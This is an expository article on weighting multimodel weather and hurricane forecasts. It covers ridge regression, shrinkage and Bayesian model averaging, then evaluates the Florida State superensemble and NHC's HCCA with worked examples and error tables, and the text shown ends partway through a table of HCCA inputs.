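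Ridge regression keeps all the combinations but limits the size of the weights. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, *λ*Σ*aᵢ*², which adds *λ* to each member's variance in the normal equations. With *λ* = 10, the singular values in the example become 59 and 11, so their ratio falls from 49 to about 5. As *λ* grows, all the weights approach zero and the forecast approaches the training average.

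A penalty can instead pull the weights towards equality. In 2007 Timothy DelSole proposed penalizing each weight's distance from 1/*N*, so that a strong penalty produces the plain average of the *N* members. Siegert and Stephenson's version pulls the weights towards a common value estimated from the data. As the penalty grows, their forecast approaches a single line fitted to the members' average, the method that had worked best for Kharin and Zwiers.

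The following table shows how sampling noise affects these methods. In one training sample, the two models' covariances with the observations are 17 and 15, and in another they are 15.5 and 16.5. With 30 independent cases, a change of this size could easily arise by chance.

| Method | Weights from first sample | Weights from second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.33, −0.67 | −0.17, 0.83 |
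| Singular value decomposition, small value discarded | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Ridge regression, *λ* = 10 | 0.36, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.32 |
| Shrinkage towards 1/2, *λ* = 10 | 0.45, 0.27 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| Shrinkage towards a common value, *λ* = 10 | 0.42, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.37 |

Both models are useful, but ordinary regression gives one of them a negative weight, and a different one each time. The penalized methods still give more weight to the model that did better in the sample, but only slightly more.

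Krishnamurti and colleagues wrote that singular value decomposition "removes the ill conditioning of the covariance matrix entirely". Their early weather and seasonal forecasts were more skilful with it than with the older way of solving the equations. But if the method discards a difference between two models that carries information about the weather, the forecast loses that information. Forecasters also have to choose the threshold below which a singular value counts as small.

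The penalties brought smaller gains over equal weights. In Siegert and Stephenson's test, shrinkage undid the loss of accuracy from ordinary regression, but its squared error of 0.277 was only 1 percent below the 0.281 for equal weights. They thought a difference this small could easily be due to chance. In the Pacific temperature test, Peña and van den Dool compared four versions of ridge regression with the equal-weight mean for 24 combinations of starting month and lead time. When they fitted each grid point separately, the four versions beat the equal-weight mean in only 10 to 13 of the 24.

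They also tried a cruder method that ignores the correlations between members, regressing each model separately on the observations and rescaling the slopes to sum to one. Before they added data from other grid points, this did better than any version of ridge regression. The US National Blend of Models also doesn't use covariances. When they penalized departures from these cruder weights, the best scores came with *λ* between about 0.6 and 2.0, although 0.5 or less was usually enough to make ridge weights stable. The best penalized weights still beat the cruder weights alone, so the correlations contained some usable information, but it helped only when heavily damped.

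*λ* must also be estimated from limited data. DelSole tried to find the best value for each grid point, but Peña and van den Dool report that this brought no improvement when he tested it on years he had not used to choose the values.

### Borrowing cases from neighbouring grid points

A forecaster who can't get more years of data can fit one set of weights to data from several neighbouring places. Peña and van den Dool pooled each grid point with the eight around it and used every run in each model's ensemble (nine or more) instead of only the ensemble mean. Ridge regression now beat the equal-weight mean in 18 to 22 of the 24 combinations, depending on the version. When they pooled all points between 30°S and 30°N, it did so in 20 to 22. The average improvement in correlation was still modest, but it was much more consistent.

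Pooling nine grid points supplies fewer than nine times as many independent cases, because neighbouring points warm and cool together. The extra ensemble runs add even fewer, since all of a model's runs for a given month have the same observed outcome. But they also increase each member's variance in the equations, as a ridge penalty does, because a single run contains random variations that the ensemble mean has averaged out.

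The gains also depended on how much the models differed in skill. They were largest in the western Pacific, where some models were much worse than others and ridge regression could reduce the weaker models' influence. In the central and eastern Pacific, where all the models did well after bias correction, weighting made little difference. Pooling over too wide an area can hide these differences, because a model that is poor in the west but good in the east gets the same weight in both.

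Chen and van den Dool (2017), in *Combination of Multimodel Probabilistic Forecasts Using an Optimal Weighting System*, applied similar methods over North America. They used eight models and the years 1982 to 2010 to forecast the probability that a season's temperature or rainfall would be above, near or below normal. Their system dropped models that showed no skill in training or got negative weights, then fitted the rest by ridge regression with shrinkage towards equal weights, pooling blocks of nine grid points. Over the continent as a whole, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the normal probabilities rose by 0.02 to 0.05 for temperature and 0.03 to 0.05 for rainfall.

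The design probably exaggerates these gains. At each grid point, Chen and van den Dool compared ridge weights, the cruder skill-based weights and equal weights on years left out of training, kept whichever scored best, and reported the scores for those same years. The system therefore could not score worse than equal weights, and would have shown some improvement even if the three methods had been equally good. The largest improvements came where the system dropped the most models, and Chen and van den Dool conclude that dropping models mattered more than varying the weights of the rest. An equal-weight average of well-chosen models might have given much of the same improvement.

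They also checked whether unequal weights gave significantly smaller errors than equal ones, using a test from *Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi‐model forecasting?* (DelSole, Yang and Tippett, 2012). The test counts a forecast with every weight at zero as equally weighted. At the 5 percent level, unequal weights were significantly better over 4 to 26 percent of North American land for temperature and 6 to 17 percent for rainfall, depending on the season, lead time and category. These shares are higher than DelSole and colleagues had found, but about 5 percent of the land would pass by chance alone, and choosing the best method at each point raises that figure.

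There is less evidence from subseasonal forecasts, which look two weeks to two months ahead. Chen and van den Dool cite a 2016 study by Wanders and Wood in which weighting significantly improved temperature and rainfall forecasts after the forecasts had been averaged over large regions. The study divided the world into only 22 regions, so forecasters could not use its results directly to distinguish one part of the United States from another. Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues review the later studies in *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023). They find agreement that multimodel forecasts generally match or beat single models, but relatively little work on how best to combine the models. The most common method pools all the models' runs into one large ensemble.

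### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging rules out negative weights because its weights are probabilities, which can't be negative and must sum to one. The method turns each model's forecast into a probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on the forecast after bias removal. The final forecast is a weighted mixture of these distributions. Each model's weight is its posterior probability of being the best model, given how well it predicted the training data.

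The mean of the mixture therefore lies between the lowest and highest corrected members. If two members are identical, the training data can't determine how to divide the weight between them, but the division doesn't affect the forecast, and neither weight can grow without limit. Unlike an ordinary superensemble, the mixture also gives a range of possible outcomes, which widens when the members disagree.

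Without negative weights, the combination can no longer use a poorer member to detect an error it shares with a better one. In the two-member example with *r* = 0.8, the best weights are then 0 for the poorer member and 1 for the better, and the error is 60 miles instead of 56.9. This loss is small compared with the damage a badly estimated negative weight can do. The loss rises to 11 miles at *r* = 0.9, but the ideal weights are then even more extreme and harder to estimate.

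Bayesian model averaging also learns its weights from past cases, so a short record can still produce poor weights. Bach and Ghil also note that it gives each model the same weight for every variable. They developed a method that lets the weights vary between variables, and its errors were significantly smaller than those of an unweighted combination in tests on Lorenz96, a small chaotic model often used for this purpose. As in Florida State's low-order experiments, such a model can supply far more data than is available for hurricane forecasting.

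Researchers have little theory to guide the choice between these restrictions. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) calls the use of constraints in practice "rather arbitrary", whether they require weights to be non-negative, sum to one or stay below a certain size.

### Using today's forecasts to set the weights

All these methods derive weights from past errors, so a normally reliable member keeps its weight even when today's forecast from it is far from all the others. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, add the current forecasts to the calculation. In its simplest form, their method chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize

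Σ*wᵢ*²*dᵢ*² + *λ*Σ(*wᵢ* − *sᵢ*)².

Here *dᵢ* is the distance of member *i*'s forecast from the centre of the group, and *sᵢ* is a prior weight based on that member's record. The first term reduces the weight of outliers, and the second pulls all the weights towards their prior values.

Suppose four track models have equal records, so each *sᵢ* is 0.25. Three of them forecast a storm at the same point and the fourth forecasts it 400 miles further east. The plain average is 100 miles east of the three and 300 miles west of the fourth. If that average is the centre and *λ* is 30,000 square miles, each weight is inversely proportional to *dᵢ*² + *λ*, which is 40,000 for the three and 120,000 for the outlier. The weights are then 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which puts the combined forecast 40 miles east of the three. A larger *λ* would leave it closer to the plain average.

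This would have limited the effect of an outlier like the one in the five-day consensus for Hurricane Kate, but it would also suppress a lone model that happened to be right. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who departs from the group may have useful private information, so they include past performance.

Su and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of Walmart product sales and on economic forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where participants come and go. It outperformed the benchmark methods in both, including those that used only past performance or only current forecasts. It performed consistently well when the two terms had similar influence, and it tended to rely more on past performance as the number of forecasters grew. They also prove that, as the number of forecasters increases, the method's squared error approaches its lower limit at the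 same rate as the simple mean's.

The proof assumes that the forecasts are independent draws from a common distribution, which isn't true of a handful of weather models that share data and physics. The method addresses the problem of a single model in the wrong place, but not that of a whole group in the wrong place. For the few collinear members of a hurricane consensus, Su and colleagues cite a more direct simplification, proposed by Soule and colleagues in 2024. It estimates a separate error variance for each member but assumes the same correlation between every pair, so ten members require 11 estimates instead of 55.

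## The Florida State hurricane superensemble

A hurricane forecast needs only three numbers at each lead time: the latitude and longitude of the storm's centre, and the storm's intensity. The Florida State hurricane superensemble (FSSE) fits each number separately, so it needs fewer than 200 weights, compared with seven million for the global system. But it has far fewer past cases to learn from, and the main alternative, a plain average of the best track-forecasting models, was already hard to improve on.

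### Adding up 12-hour changes

For Pacific storms, Vijaya Kumar, Krishnamurti and colleagues, in *Numerical Prediction of Typhoon Tracks and Intensity using a Multimodel Superensemble*, regressed observed latitudes and longitudes on the forecast ones. For Atlantic hurricanes the group used increments instead, meaning the changes in latitude, longitude or intensity over 12 hours. *Hurricane Forecasts Using a Suite of Large-Scale Models* gives the formula as

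*Sⱼ* = *Ōⱼ* + Σ *aᵢⱼ*(*Fᵢⱼ* − *F̄ᵢⱼ*).

This is the general superensemble equation, but each value is a change over the 12 hours ending at lead time *j*. The calculation adds these changes to the storm's current position, so the 72-hour position is the current position plus six changes. If the weights were close to zero, the forecast storm would move like the average storm at that lead time.

Averaging increments also prevents sudden jumps when a member drops out partway through a forecast. Suppose three models put a storm at 75, 76 and 80°W after 84 hours, and the third model's forecast ends there because its storm has dissipated. The average position then shifts from 77 to 75.5°W, even if neither of the other models moves the storm. Averaging increments avoids this jump because it uses only how far each remaining model moves the storm.

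The drawback is that the regression minimizes the error of each 12-hour change, not the error of the resulting position. Suppose two models each have a typical error of 30 kilometres in every 12-hour eastward change. If the first model's errors are independent from one step to the next, they add up to about 30 × √6 = 73 kilometres after 72 hours. If the second model moves a given storm consistently too fast or consistently too slowly, its errors add up to 180 kilometres. The regressions for the individual steps cannot distinguish the two models, although the first is far more accurate at three days. A regression on 72-hour positions would detect the difference.

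### Members and training cases

In 2004 and 2005, FSSE used these members:

| Member | What it is | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| OFCI | NHC's previous official forecast | Track and intensity |
| UKMI | UK global model | Track and intensity |
| GFSI | US global model (GFS) | Track and intensity |
| NGPI | US Navy global model (NOGAPS) | Track |
| GFDI | US regional hurricane model (GFDL) | Track |
| GUNA | Plain average of UKMI, GFSI, NGPI and GFDI | Track |
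| DSHP | SHIPS, a statistical intensity model, with weakening over land | Intensity |
| SHF5 | SHIFOR5, the statistical baseline for intensity | Intensity |

With ten lead times, six track members and five intensity members, the full system has 170 weights.

GUNA is the exact average of four other members, so the equations for the weights have no unique solution. For example, raising GUNA's weight by 0.4 and lowering the weight of each of the four by 0.1 would leave every forecast unchanged. The group doesn't explain how it dealt with this. Its worked examples have only five members, so they would avoid the problem if GUNA or one of the four was left out.

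Including GUNA also meant that forecasts were available less often. The group had seen some bad forecasts when it combined only two or three members, so it made none when three or more were missing. Losing one of GUNA's four models removed two track members, the model itself and GUNA, and losing a second model removed a third member. FSSE could therefore make a track forecast only if no more than one of the four models was missing.

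At the start of a season, the training phase consisted mainly of the previous season's forecasts. The group added each new storm once it had ended, so the record grew during the season. For two hurricanes of 2004, the numbers of training cases were:

| Lead time | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances | 433 | 394 | 299 | 224 | 115 | 91 |
| Ivan | 481 | 440 | 341 | 260 | 143 | 115 |

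These records were longer than the 60 past forecasts in the group's early rule of thumb, but they were shortest at five days, where errors are largest. Only long-lived storms provide five-day forecasts, so the 91 cases for Frances amount to far fewer independent cases.

The group trained only on Atlantic storms because it had found that the models behave differently in different oceans. Dividing the Atlantic into smaller regions made the forecasts worse, probably because it left too few cases in each. The method therefore uses a single bias value for each model at each lead time across the whole Atlantic. If a model moves storms too slowly near Africa and too fast near Florida, the two errors may cancel in the average, leaving both uncorrected.

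### One step of a forecast for Hurricane Ivan

The group's longitude example covers the step from 60 to 72 hours in a forecast for Hurricane Ivan in 2004. In training, storms had moved an average of 0.44 degrees west over these 12 hours. The five members contributed as follows, with westward motion positive:

| Member | Forecast change | Training average | Departure | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
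| 1 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.117 |

The contributions sum to 0.81, and adding 0.44 gives 1.25. The group's figure is 1.24, probably because it used unrounded weights. The superensemble had put Ivan at 79.30°W after 60 hours, so its 72-hour forecast was 79.30 + 1.24 = 80.54°W. The observed longitude was 80.40°W and the plain mean was 79.66°W. A degree of longitude in the Caribbean is about 105 kilometres, so the superensemble was about 15 kilometres too far west and the plain mean about 80 kilometres too far east.

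Most of this advantage came from earlier steps. The five members moved the storm an average of 0.92 degrees in this step, so if the plain mean used the same members, its position after 60 hours was 78.74°W. The superensemble was then 0.56 degrees farther west, and this step added the remaining 0.32.

Within the step, the superensemble differed from the plain mean almost entirely because of its weights. A bias-removed mean would have moved the storm 0.88 degrees, slightly less than the plain mean. The superensemble moved it farther because members 1 and 4, which had the largest weights, also forecast the fastest westward motion.

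In the group's latitude example, for a forecast four to five days ahead, the weights made the forecast less accurate. The superensemble predicted that the storm would move 1.10 degrees north, from 25.53 to 26.63°N, but the observed latitude was 27.10°N. The members' average change of 1.34 degrees would have given 26.87°N from the same starting point. A bias-removed mean would also have been closer to the observed latitude.

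### Hurricane Rita's intensity

The intensity example is a 96-hour forecast for Hurricane Rita that began at 06 UTC on 19 September 2005. The superensemble forecast a wind of 130 miles per hour and the plain mean forecast 89, while the observed wind was 138.

The arithmetic covers only the last 12 hours. The average observed change in training was −3.93 miles per hour and the members' weighted departures added 3.58, so the superensemble forecast a change of −0.35. The members forecast an average change of −0.46. These changes are almost the same, so nearly all of the 41-mile-per-hour gap already existed at 84 hours, when the superensemble forecast was 130.36 miles per hour. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not how the superensemble came to forecast such a strong storm.

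Single cases like this prove that a superensemble can go far beyond its members' average and be right, but not how often it is right when it does so, because the group picked the cases after the storms had occurred. The group called the Rita result "a very typical outcome for the 2005 season", but this contradicts its own averages for that season, in which the statistical model DSHP had smaller intensity errors than the superensemble from 72 to 108 hours, a range that includes the Rita forecast.

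The superensemble's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Over all its five-day forecasts for Rita, its average error was 9 metres per second, or about 17 knots, and the group puts the members' errors at two to three times that. NHC's forecasters did about as well, with an official five-day error for Rita of 17.7 knots, according to *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Franklin, 2006).

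A month later, Hurricane Wilma strengthened from barely Category 1 to Category 5 in 24 hours. The superensemble forecast a slightly stronger storm than its members did, but its forecast was still far too weak. The group nevertheless cites 2005 as evidence that the superensemble can predict rapid intensification when most members fail to, although of these two storms, only Rita supports that claim.

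### The official forecast as a member

OFCI brings human judgement into the superensemble. It is the official forecast that NHC issued six hours earlier, shifted to start from the storm's current position. The group included it because it regularly outperformed most models. They report that it had a "demonstrable positive impact" but do not give the size of the improvement.

A forecaster sees satellite images, aircraft reports and more models than FSSE uses, and may recognise situations in which a particular model tends to fail. But forecasters also rely heavily on the same models, so their errors resemble those of a consensus. Suppose a consensus has a 48-hour error of 96 nautical miles and the official forecast has an error of 100. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of the two forecasts has an error of 95.5 nautical miles, only half a mile better than the consensus alone.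 If the correlation is 0.8, the error is about 93.

Experience in the western Pacific suggests that forecasters can't easily improve a consensus by choosing among its members. In *Consensus approach to track forecasting*, Jeffries and Fukada describe a trial in 2000 at the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center, where forecasters dropped models they judged to be wrong. When five models were available, the 72-hour error was 320 kilometres for the plain average of all five and 387 kilometres for the forecasters' selection.

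OFCI probably adds more to intensity forecasts. Franklin found that the official intensity forecasts for the 2005 Atlantic season beat all the objective models, including FSSE. Several of FSSE's other intensity members were weak, so a good human forecast could noticeably improve the combined forecast.

Including OFCI complicates any claim that the superensemble beats forecasters. The group says that the superensemble outperformed OFCI "on most occasions", but OFCI is older than the forecast NHC issues at the same time. A 24-hour OFCI forecast is based on a 30-hour official forecast. In 2005 the official track error averaged 60 nautical miles at 24 hours and 84 at 36, so it was probably about 72 at 30 hours. Shifting the forecast to the current position removes some of the extra error, but OFCI is still easier to beat than the current official forecast.

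Even if FSSE beat the current official forecast, that would not show that a statistical method had beaten a forecaster, because FSSE uses the forecaster's previous forecast. Franklin made the same objection, writing that OFCI blurs the line between objective guidance and the specialist's own forecast. There is also a feedback loop, because forecasters consult FSSE and their forecast becomes one of its members six hours later. An error they take from FSSE can therefore return to it. The loop may also help keep successive track forecasts consistent, which the group counts among FSSE's strengths.

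### Tests from 1998 to 2000

The first Atlantic test, on the 1998 season, avoided this problem because its members were all computer models (Florida State's own, plus GFDL, UKMO and NOGAPS). The group forecast each storm with weights fitted to all the other storms of the season. Jeffries and Fukada give the average errors as about 125, 190 and 260 kilometres at 24, 48 and 72 hours, significantly smaller than those of each member and the official forecast.

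Because the group left out only the storm it was forecasting, the weights for an August storm also drew on storms from September and October, which a forecaster in August could not have used. The group chose this design because some of the models had changed greatly after 1997, so the test also avoided the problem of outdated weights. In real-time forecasts in 2005, FSSE's errors were about 92, 178 and 290 kilometres. The three-day error was larger than in the 1998 test, even though the models had improved for seven years. The storms were different, so this is only a rough indication that the test overstated the method's accuracy.

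Williford's analysis of the group's real-time forecasts in 1999 found that the superensemble's track and intensity errors were generally smaller than those of all its member models. Krishnamurti and colleagues single out Hurricane Lenny, which moved from west to east across the Caribbean, opposite to the usual direction. They report that the superensemble improved forecasts of its position by about 125, 200 and 350 kilometres at one, two and three days. Lenny was a hard test because the method adds departures to the average motion of its training storms, which was in the opposite direction.

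The Pacific tests covered 158 storms from 1998 to 2000, with five or six members from the European, US, British and Japanese weather centres. Each year the group trained on roughly the first half of the storms, between 100 and 150 forecast days, and tested on the rest, about 115 days. This design is closer to real use than the 1998 Atlantic test, although a forecaster would have had no superensemble for the first half of each season. Vijaya Kumar, Krishnamurti and colleagues, in *Multimodel Superensemble Forecasting of Tropical Cyclones in the Pacific*, give these improvements over the best model:

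| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track (km) | 61 | 138 | 159 | 198 |
| Intensity (knots) | 5 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

The track improvements are very large, equal over the first three days to 30 to 40 percent of the Joint Typhoon Warning Center's average official error in the western North Pacific in the same years. Plain averaging could probably have achieved part of this. When the centre recalculated its 1998 forecasts as a plain consensus, the errors were 18 to 22 percent below the official ones, but in 1999 the consensus errors were only 4 to 13 percent lower.

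The intensity improvements can be explained more simply by the weakness of the member models. These were mostly global models, whose grids are too coarse for the core of a strong typhoon, so even the best of them forecast intensity poorly. In the 2005 Atlantic season, three global models had 48-hour intensity errors of 26 to 29 knots, while SHIFOR5, a statistical model that uses no data on the surrounding atmosphere, had an error of 23 knots. The Pacific comparison included no such model. In the Atlantic comparison, which did, Krishnamurti and colleagues found the superensemble's intensity forecasts "only marginally better than those of the best models".

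Vijaya Kumar and colleagues showed with the 2000 Atlantic season that old weights can fail badly. Many models had changed since 1999, and a superensemble with the 1999 weights had larger errors than its members and their plain mean. The superensemble regained its skill when the group used the 2000 history instead.

### The Atlantic seasons of 2004 to 2006

FSSE had its best season in 2004, after few changes to the models. The group compared about 300 forecasts at 12 hours and 129 at 120 hours. The superensemble had the smallest track and intensity errors at every lead time, improving on other models and consensus forecasts by up to 15 percent for track and 11 percent for intensity. At five days, its track error was 39 kilometres smaller than the best model's.

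Bias removal probably contributed to this. For Frances and Ivan, several members repeatedly forecast tracks too far to the right, and the superensemble reduced this shared error considerably. But GUNA was slightly better than the superensemble for Jeanne at 72 hours, and for Karl at 120 hours the superensemble did worse than GUNA, GUNS and the plain mean of its own members. The comparison did not include a bias-removed mean, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of bias removal.

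The group also reports that the superensemble's forecasts for 2004 to 2006 were statistically significant at every lead time. Its test divides the difference between the superensemble and the members' mean by a measure of how much the members disagree. This can show that the two forecasts differ, but not which is more accurate, so a superensemble that shifted a storm's forecast position far in the wrong direction would also pass.

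In 2005 the GFS, UK and Navy models all changed substantially, while FSSE's weights still came largely from 2004. Franklin scored the forecasts on the same Atlantic cases:

| Lead time | Cases | Official (n mi) | GUNA (n mi) | FSSE (n mi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 398 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| 24 h | 358 | 54.2 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| 48 h | 268 | 100.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| 72 h | 183 | 146.1 | 148.0 | 156.6 |
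| 96 h | 110 | 195.6 | 194.7 | 219.8 |
| 120 h | 71 | 248.4 | 249.9 | 261.9 |

FSSE and GUNA performed almost equally up to 48 hours. At 96 hours FSSE's error was 13 percent larger than GUNA's, even though GUNA was one of its members. Both beat the official forecast for the first two days by similar margins, and GUNA did so without any human input.

Franklin suggests that changes in the models' relative accuracy hurt FSSE. The GFS and GFDL had performed well at long lead times in 2004 but did relatively poorly in 2005. A plain average of four models weights each equally regardless of past performance, so such a reversal affects it less.

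For intensity, FSSE was slightly better than DSHP up to 48 hours but worse at 72 and 96. Franklin also calculated ICON, a consensus that simply averaged DSHP and GFDI. Its errors were smaller than FSSE's at every lead time from 24 hours on, by 1.1 knots at 48 hours and 2.9 at 96. NHC did not run ICON operationally that season, and anyone choosing its two members afterwards would have known they were good. But forecasters often had this average in mind, and it required no training.

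The group's research forecasts for 2006 had the smallest track errors except at 12 and 24 hours, where GUNA was slightly better. They also had the smallest intensity errors except at 120 hours, where SHIFOR5 did best. The season had only ten named storms, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the two busy seasons before it. The group reports that the superensemble also had smaller track errors than any of its members or their mean in 2007 and 2008.

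### How large were the track gains?

Krishnamurti and colleagues' early summary of the method put the improvement in hurricane positions at 100 to 250 kilometres for forecasts one to three days ahead. The later figures are far smaller:

| Comparison | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Lenny, 1999 | 125 km | 200 km | 350 km |
| Pacific 1998–2000, over the best model | 61 km | 138 km | 159 km |
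| Atlantic 2005, over the best single model | 15 km | 14 km | 12 km |
| Atlantic 2005, over GUNA | 1 km | 0 km | −16 km |

The early range can't describe the average gain over a good Atlantic forecast. NHC's official one-day error averaged 139 kilometres from 1995 to 2004, so an improvement of 100 kilometres would have left an error of only 39. The summary doesn't say what the superensemble was compared with. The range probably reflects storms that favoured the superensemble, such as Lenny and Olga, or comparisons with poor models. Krishnamurti and colleagues also estimated that the superensemble's Atlantic tracks were 25 to 35 percent better than those of the participating models. That estimate is more plausible, but a plain average of the models can provide much of an improvement over single models.

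### Eastern Pacific storms in 2004

Changes to the member models can't explain all of FSSE's failures. Jordan, Krishnamurti and Clayson checked that no member had changed significantly since 2002 before they forecast the 2004 eastern Pacific season in *Investigating the Utility of Using Cross-Oceanic Training Sets for Superensemble Forecasting*. They then compared three training sets from 2002 and 2003: 382 cases from the eastern Pacific, 429 from the Atlantic, and all 811 together.

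When trained on eastern Pacific cases, the superensemble produced track forecasts that were slightly worse than the plain averages GUNS and GUNA up to 48 hours, and much worse from 60 hours on. Adding Atlantic cases improved the track forecasts, particularly beyond three days. Training on Atlantic cases alone gave the best track forecasts of the three training sets, but these were still worse than those of GUNS and GUNA. For intensity, the combined set worked best up to 60 hours, and over that range the superensemble outperformed all its members. At longer lead times, DSHP, SHIFOR5 and OFCI regularly outperformed it.

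Training on Atlantic storms gave better track forecasts than training on storms from the ocean being forecast. This is odd, especially as the group's Atlantic system excluded other oceans on the grounds that models behave differently there. The Atlantic set was only 12 percent larger, so its size hardly explains the result. More fundamentally, Jordan and colleagues found that bias correction made the members' mean worse in many cases. The biases from 2002 and 2003 evidently did not predict those of 2004 well, even though the models were essentially the same.

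They compared the biases directly and found that, for longitude up to 72 hours ahead, the members' biases in the eastern Pacific training set had a correlation of 0.79 with their biases in 2004. From 84 to 120 hours the correlation was −0.61, so the members that erred most towards one side in training tended to err least towards that side in 2004. This fits the superensemble's poor tracks at long lead times. But the Atlantic longitude biases were negatively correlated with those of 2004 at both ranges, and Atlantic training still gave better tracks, so the correlations don't explain the whole result.

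Jordan and colleagues conclude that if biases don't persist from storm to storm, the validity of the method "could be called into question". Their evidence is limited at the lead times that matter most. They had 138 forecasts at 12 hours but only 14 at 120 hours, and those 14 could come from two or three storms. But the following season's results were similar. Franklin found that FSSE had larger track errors than both GUNA and CONU in the eastern Pacific in 2005.

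## The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) remained interested in fitted weights despite FSSE's uneven results. Before the 2015 season, it introduced the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), which it designs and runs itself.

### Why NHC built its own

NOAA set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP), originally called a Project, in 2009 after the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. It aimed to halve average track and intensity forecast errors within ten years. HFIP supported regional models such as HWRF, but a better way of combining existing forecasts could also reduce errors, with far less computing. Intensity forecasts had plenty of room for improvement. In the Atlantic seasons of 2011 to 2013, FSSE and the equal-weight consensus IVCN had more skill than any individual model, but neither had any skill beyond 72 hours.

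*An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon and Penny, 2017) describes HCCA as an "in-house" product. Like FSSE, HCCA gives its input models unequal weights based on forecasts from a training phase. It differs from FSSE in its inputs and in its real-time configuration, which NHC tailored to its own operations. *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach* (Penny, Simon and colleagues, 2018) adds that the design had to fit NHC's constraints. The main one is presumably time, since NHC issues the official forecast three hours after the start of each cycle.

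HCCA probably appealed to the National Hurricane Center (NHC) partly because NHC could control it. A private company supplied FSSE, so NHC depended on that company to change the members or retrain the system after a model upgrade. NHC's June 2026 model list marks public access to FSSE as restricted but not access to HCCA, even though some of HCCA's inputs, including the ECMWF model, are restricted.

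### Goerss's corrected consensus

James Goerss, whose tests had helped establish the plain average at NHC, was also working on a corrected consensus shortly before HCCA appeared. HFIP (2014) lists a talk he gave on 13 August 2014 about weighted and corrected consensus forecasts for track and intensity. These forecasts used a technique called Goerss Predicted Consensus Error (GPCE).

GPCE estimates the size of a consensus forecast's error by regression on quantities that forecasters know before their deadline, such as the spread among the member forecasts. Goerss and Sampson's *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecast Error* examined how well this works for the intensity consensus IVCN in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific from 2008 to 2011, and for a similar consensus that the Joint Typhoon Warning Center uses.

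A corrected consensus needs a prediction of both the error's size and its direction or, for intensity, its sign. If a regression predicts that a consensus track will be 60 miles too far east, the forecaster can move the forecast position 60 miles west. With a prediction only that the track will miss by 60 miles, the forecaster can draw a circle around the position but doesn't know which way to move it.

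A correction based on GPCE's predictors could vary from storm to storm, for example by raising the forecast intensity of weak storms and lowering that of strong ones. HCCA's regression relates the outcome only to the input models' forecasts, so its weights don't depend on the kind of storm. But it can give better models more weight than poorer ones, which a correction applied to the average cannot do.

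### How HCCA works

*A description of the real-time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, by Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018), is the main published account of the method. HCCA uses separate inputs for track and intensity, and weights each input based on a set of training forecasts. According to DeMaria and colleagues, NHC calculates the weights by multiple linear regression on the previous few hurricane seasons. The weights apply to increments, the changes in position or intensity that a model forecasts over one time step. The method also corrects the models' biases.

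This training record is longer than FSSE's was in 2004 and 2005, so it contains more storms but also more outdated versions of the models. NHC's tests suggested that the longer record was better for track forecasts, which seemed to improve with more training cases. Intensity forecasts were less sensitive to the length of the record. The number of cases needed for a reliable forecast remained hard to determine.

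A model with a small weight can still have a large influence on the forecast if it predicts a large change. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.5 and moves a storm 1 degree east in 12 hours, while another has a weight of 0.1 and moves it 6 degrees. Before any bias correction, the first model contributes 0.5 degrees and the second contributes 0.6, despite its smaller weight. HCCA's developers found such mismatches between weights and increments to be a major difficulty, and considered addressing them a main way to make further improvements.

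HCCA can also produce a forecast outside the range of its inputs, which an equal-weight average cannot. This appeared to help it forecast rapid intensification, usually defined as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, better than IVCN. The superensemble formula shows how a forecast can exceed all its inputs, although HCCA's own equations may differ. Suppose storms in the training record strengthened by an average of 2 knots in 24 hours, and the models' forecasts averaged the same. Today the models forecast increases of 16 to 24 knots, with an average of 20. If the models have equal weights that sum to 1.6, the combined forecast is 2 + 1.6 × (20 − 2), or about 31 knots.

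That forecast would be valuable if the storm strengthened rapidly. But if the storm strengthened by only 10 knots, the error would be 21 knots, compared with 10 for the plain average.

When a model is missing, a plain average can use the rest, but a regression needs new weights because each weight depends on which other models are included. In the earlier temperature example, member 2 had a weight of 0.2 alongside member 1 but 0.56 on its own. If member 1 is missing and member 2 forecasts 2 degrees above its training average, the old weight gives 20.4°C and the correct one gives 21.1°C. Forecasters can keep a set of weights for each combination of available models, or refit the weights when a model is missing, which takes very little computing.

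The age of the inputs can also affect the best weights. NHC receives ECMWF runs that start at 00 and 12 UTC, but it makes a forecast every six hours. The latest usable ECMWF run is six hours old for the forecast that begins at 18 UTC and 12 hours old for the one that begins at 00 UTC. A single weight for both would probably be too low for the six-hour-old run and too high for the 12-hour-old one.

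### The inputs

The National Hurricane Center listed 11 inputs for HCCA in June 2026:

| Input | Forecast |
|---|---|
| EMXI | ECMWF global model |
| EMN2 | Mean of the ECMWF ensemble |
| EGRI | UK global model |
| GFSI | US global model (GFS) |
| AEMI | Mean of the GFS ensemble |
| HFAI, HFBI | Two versions of HAFS, the newest US regional hurricane model |
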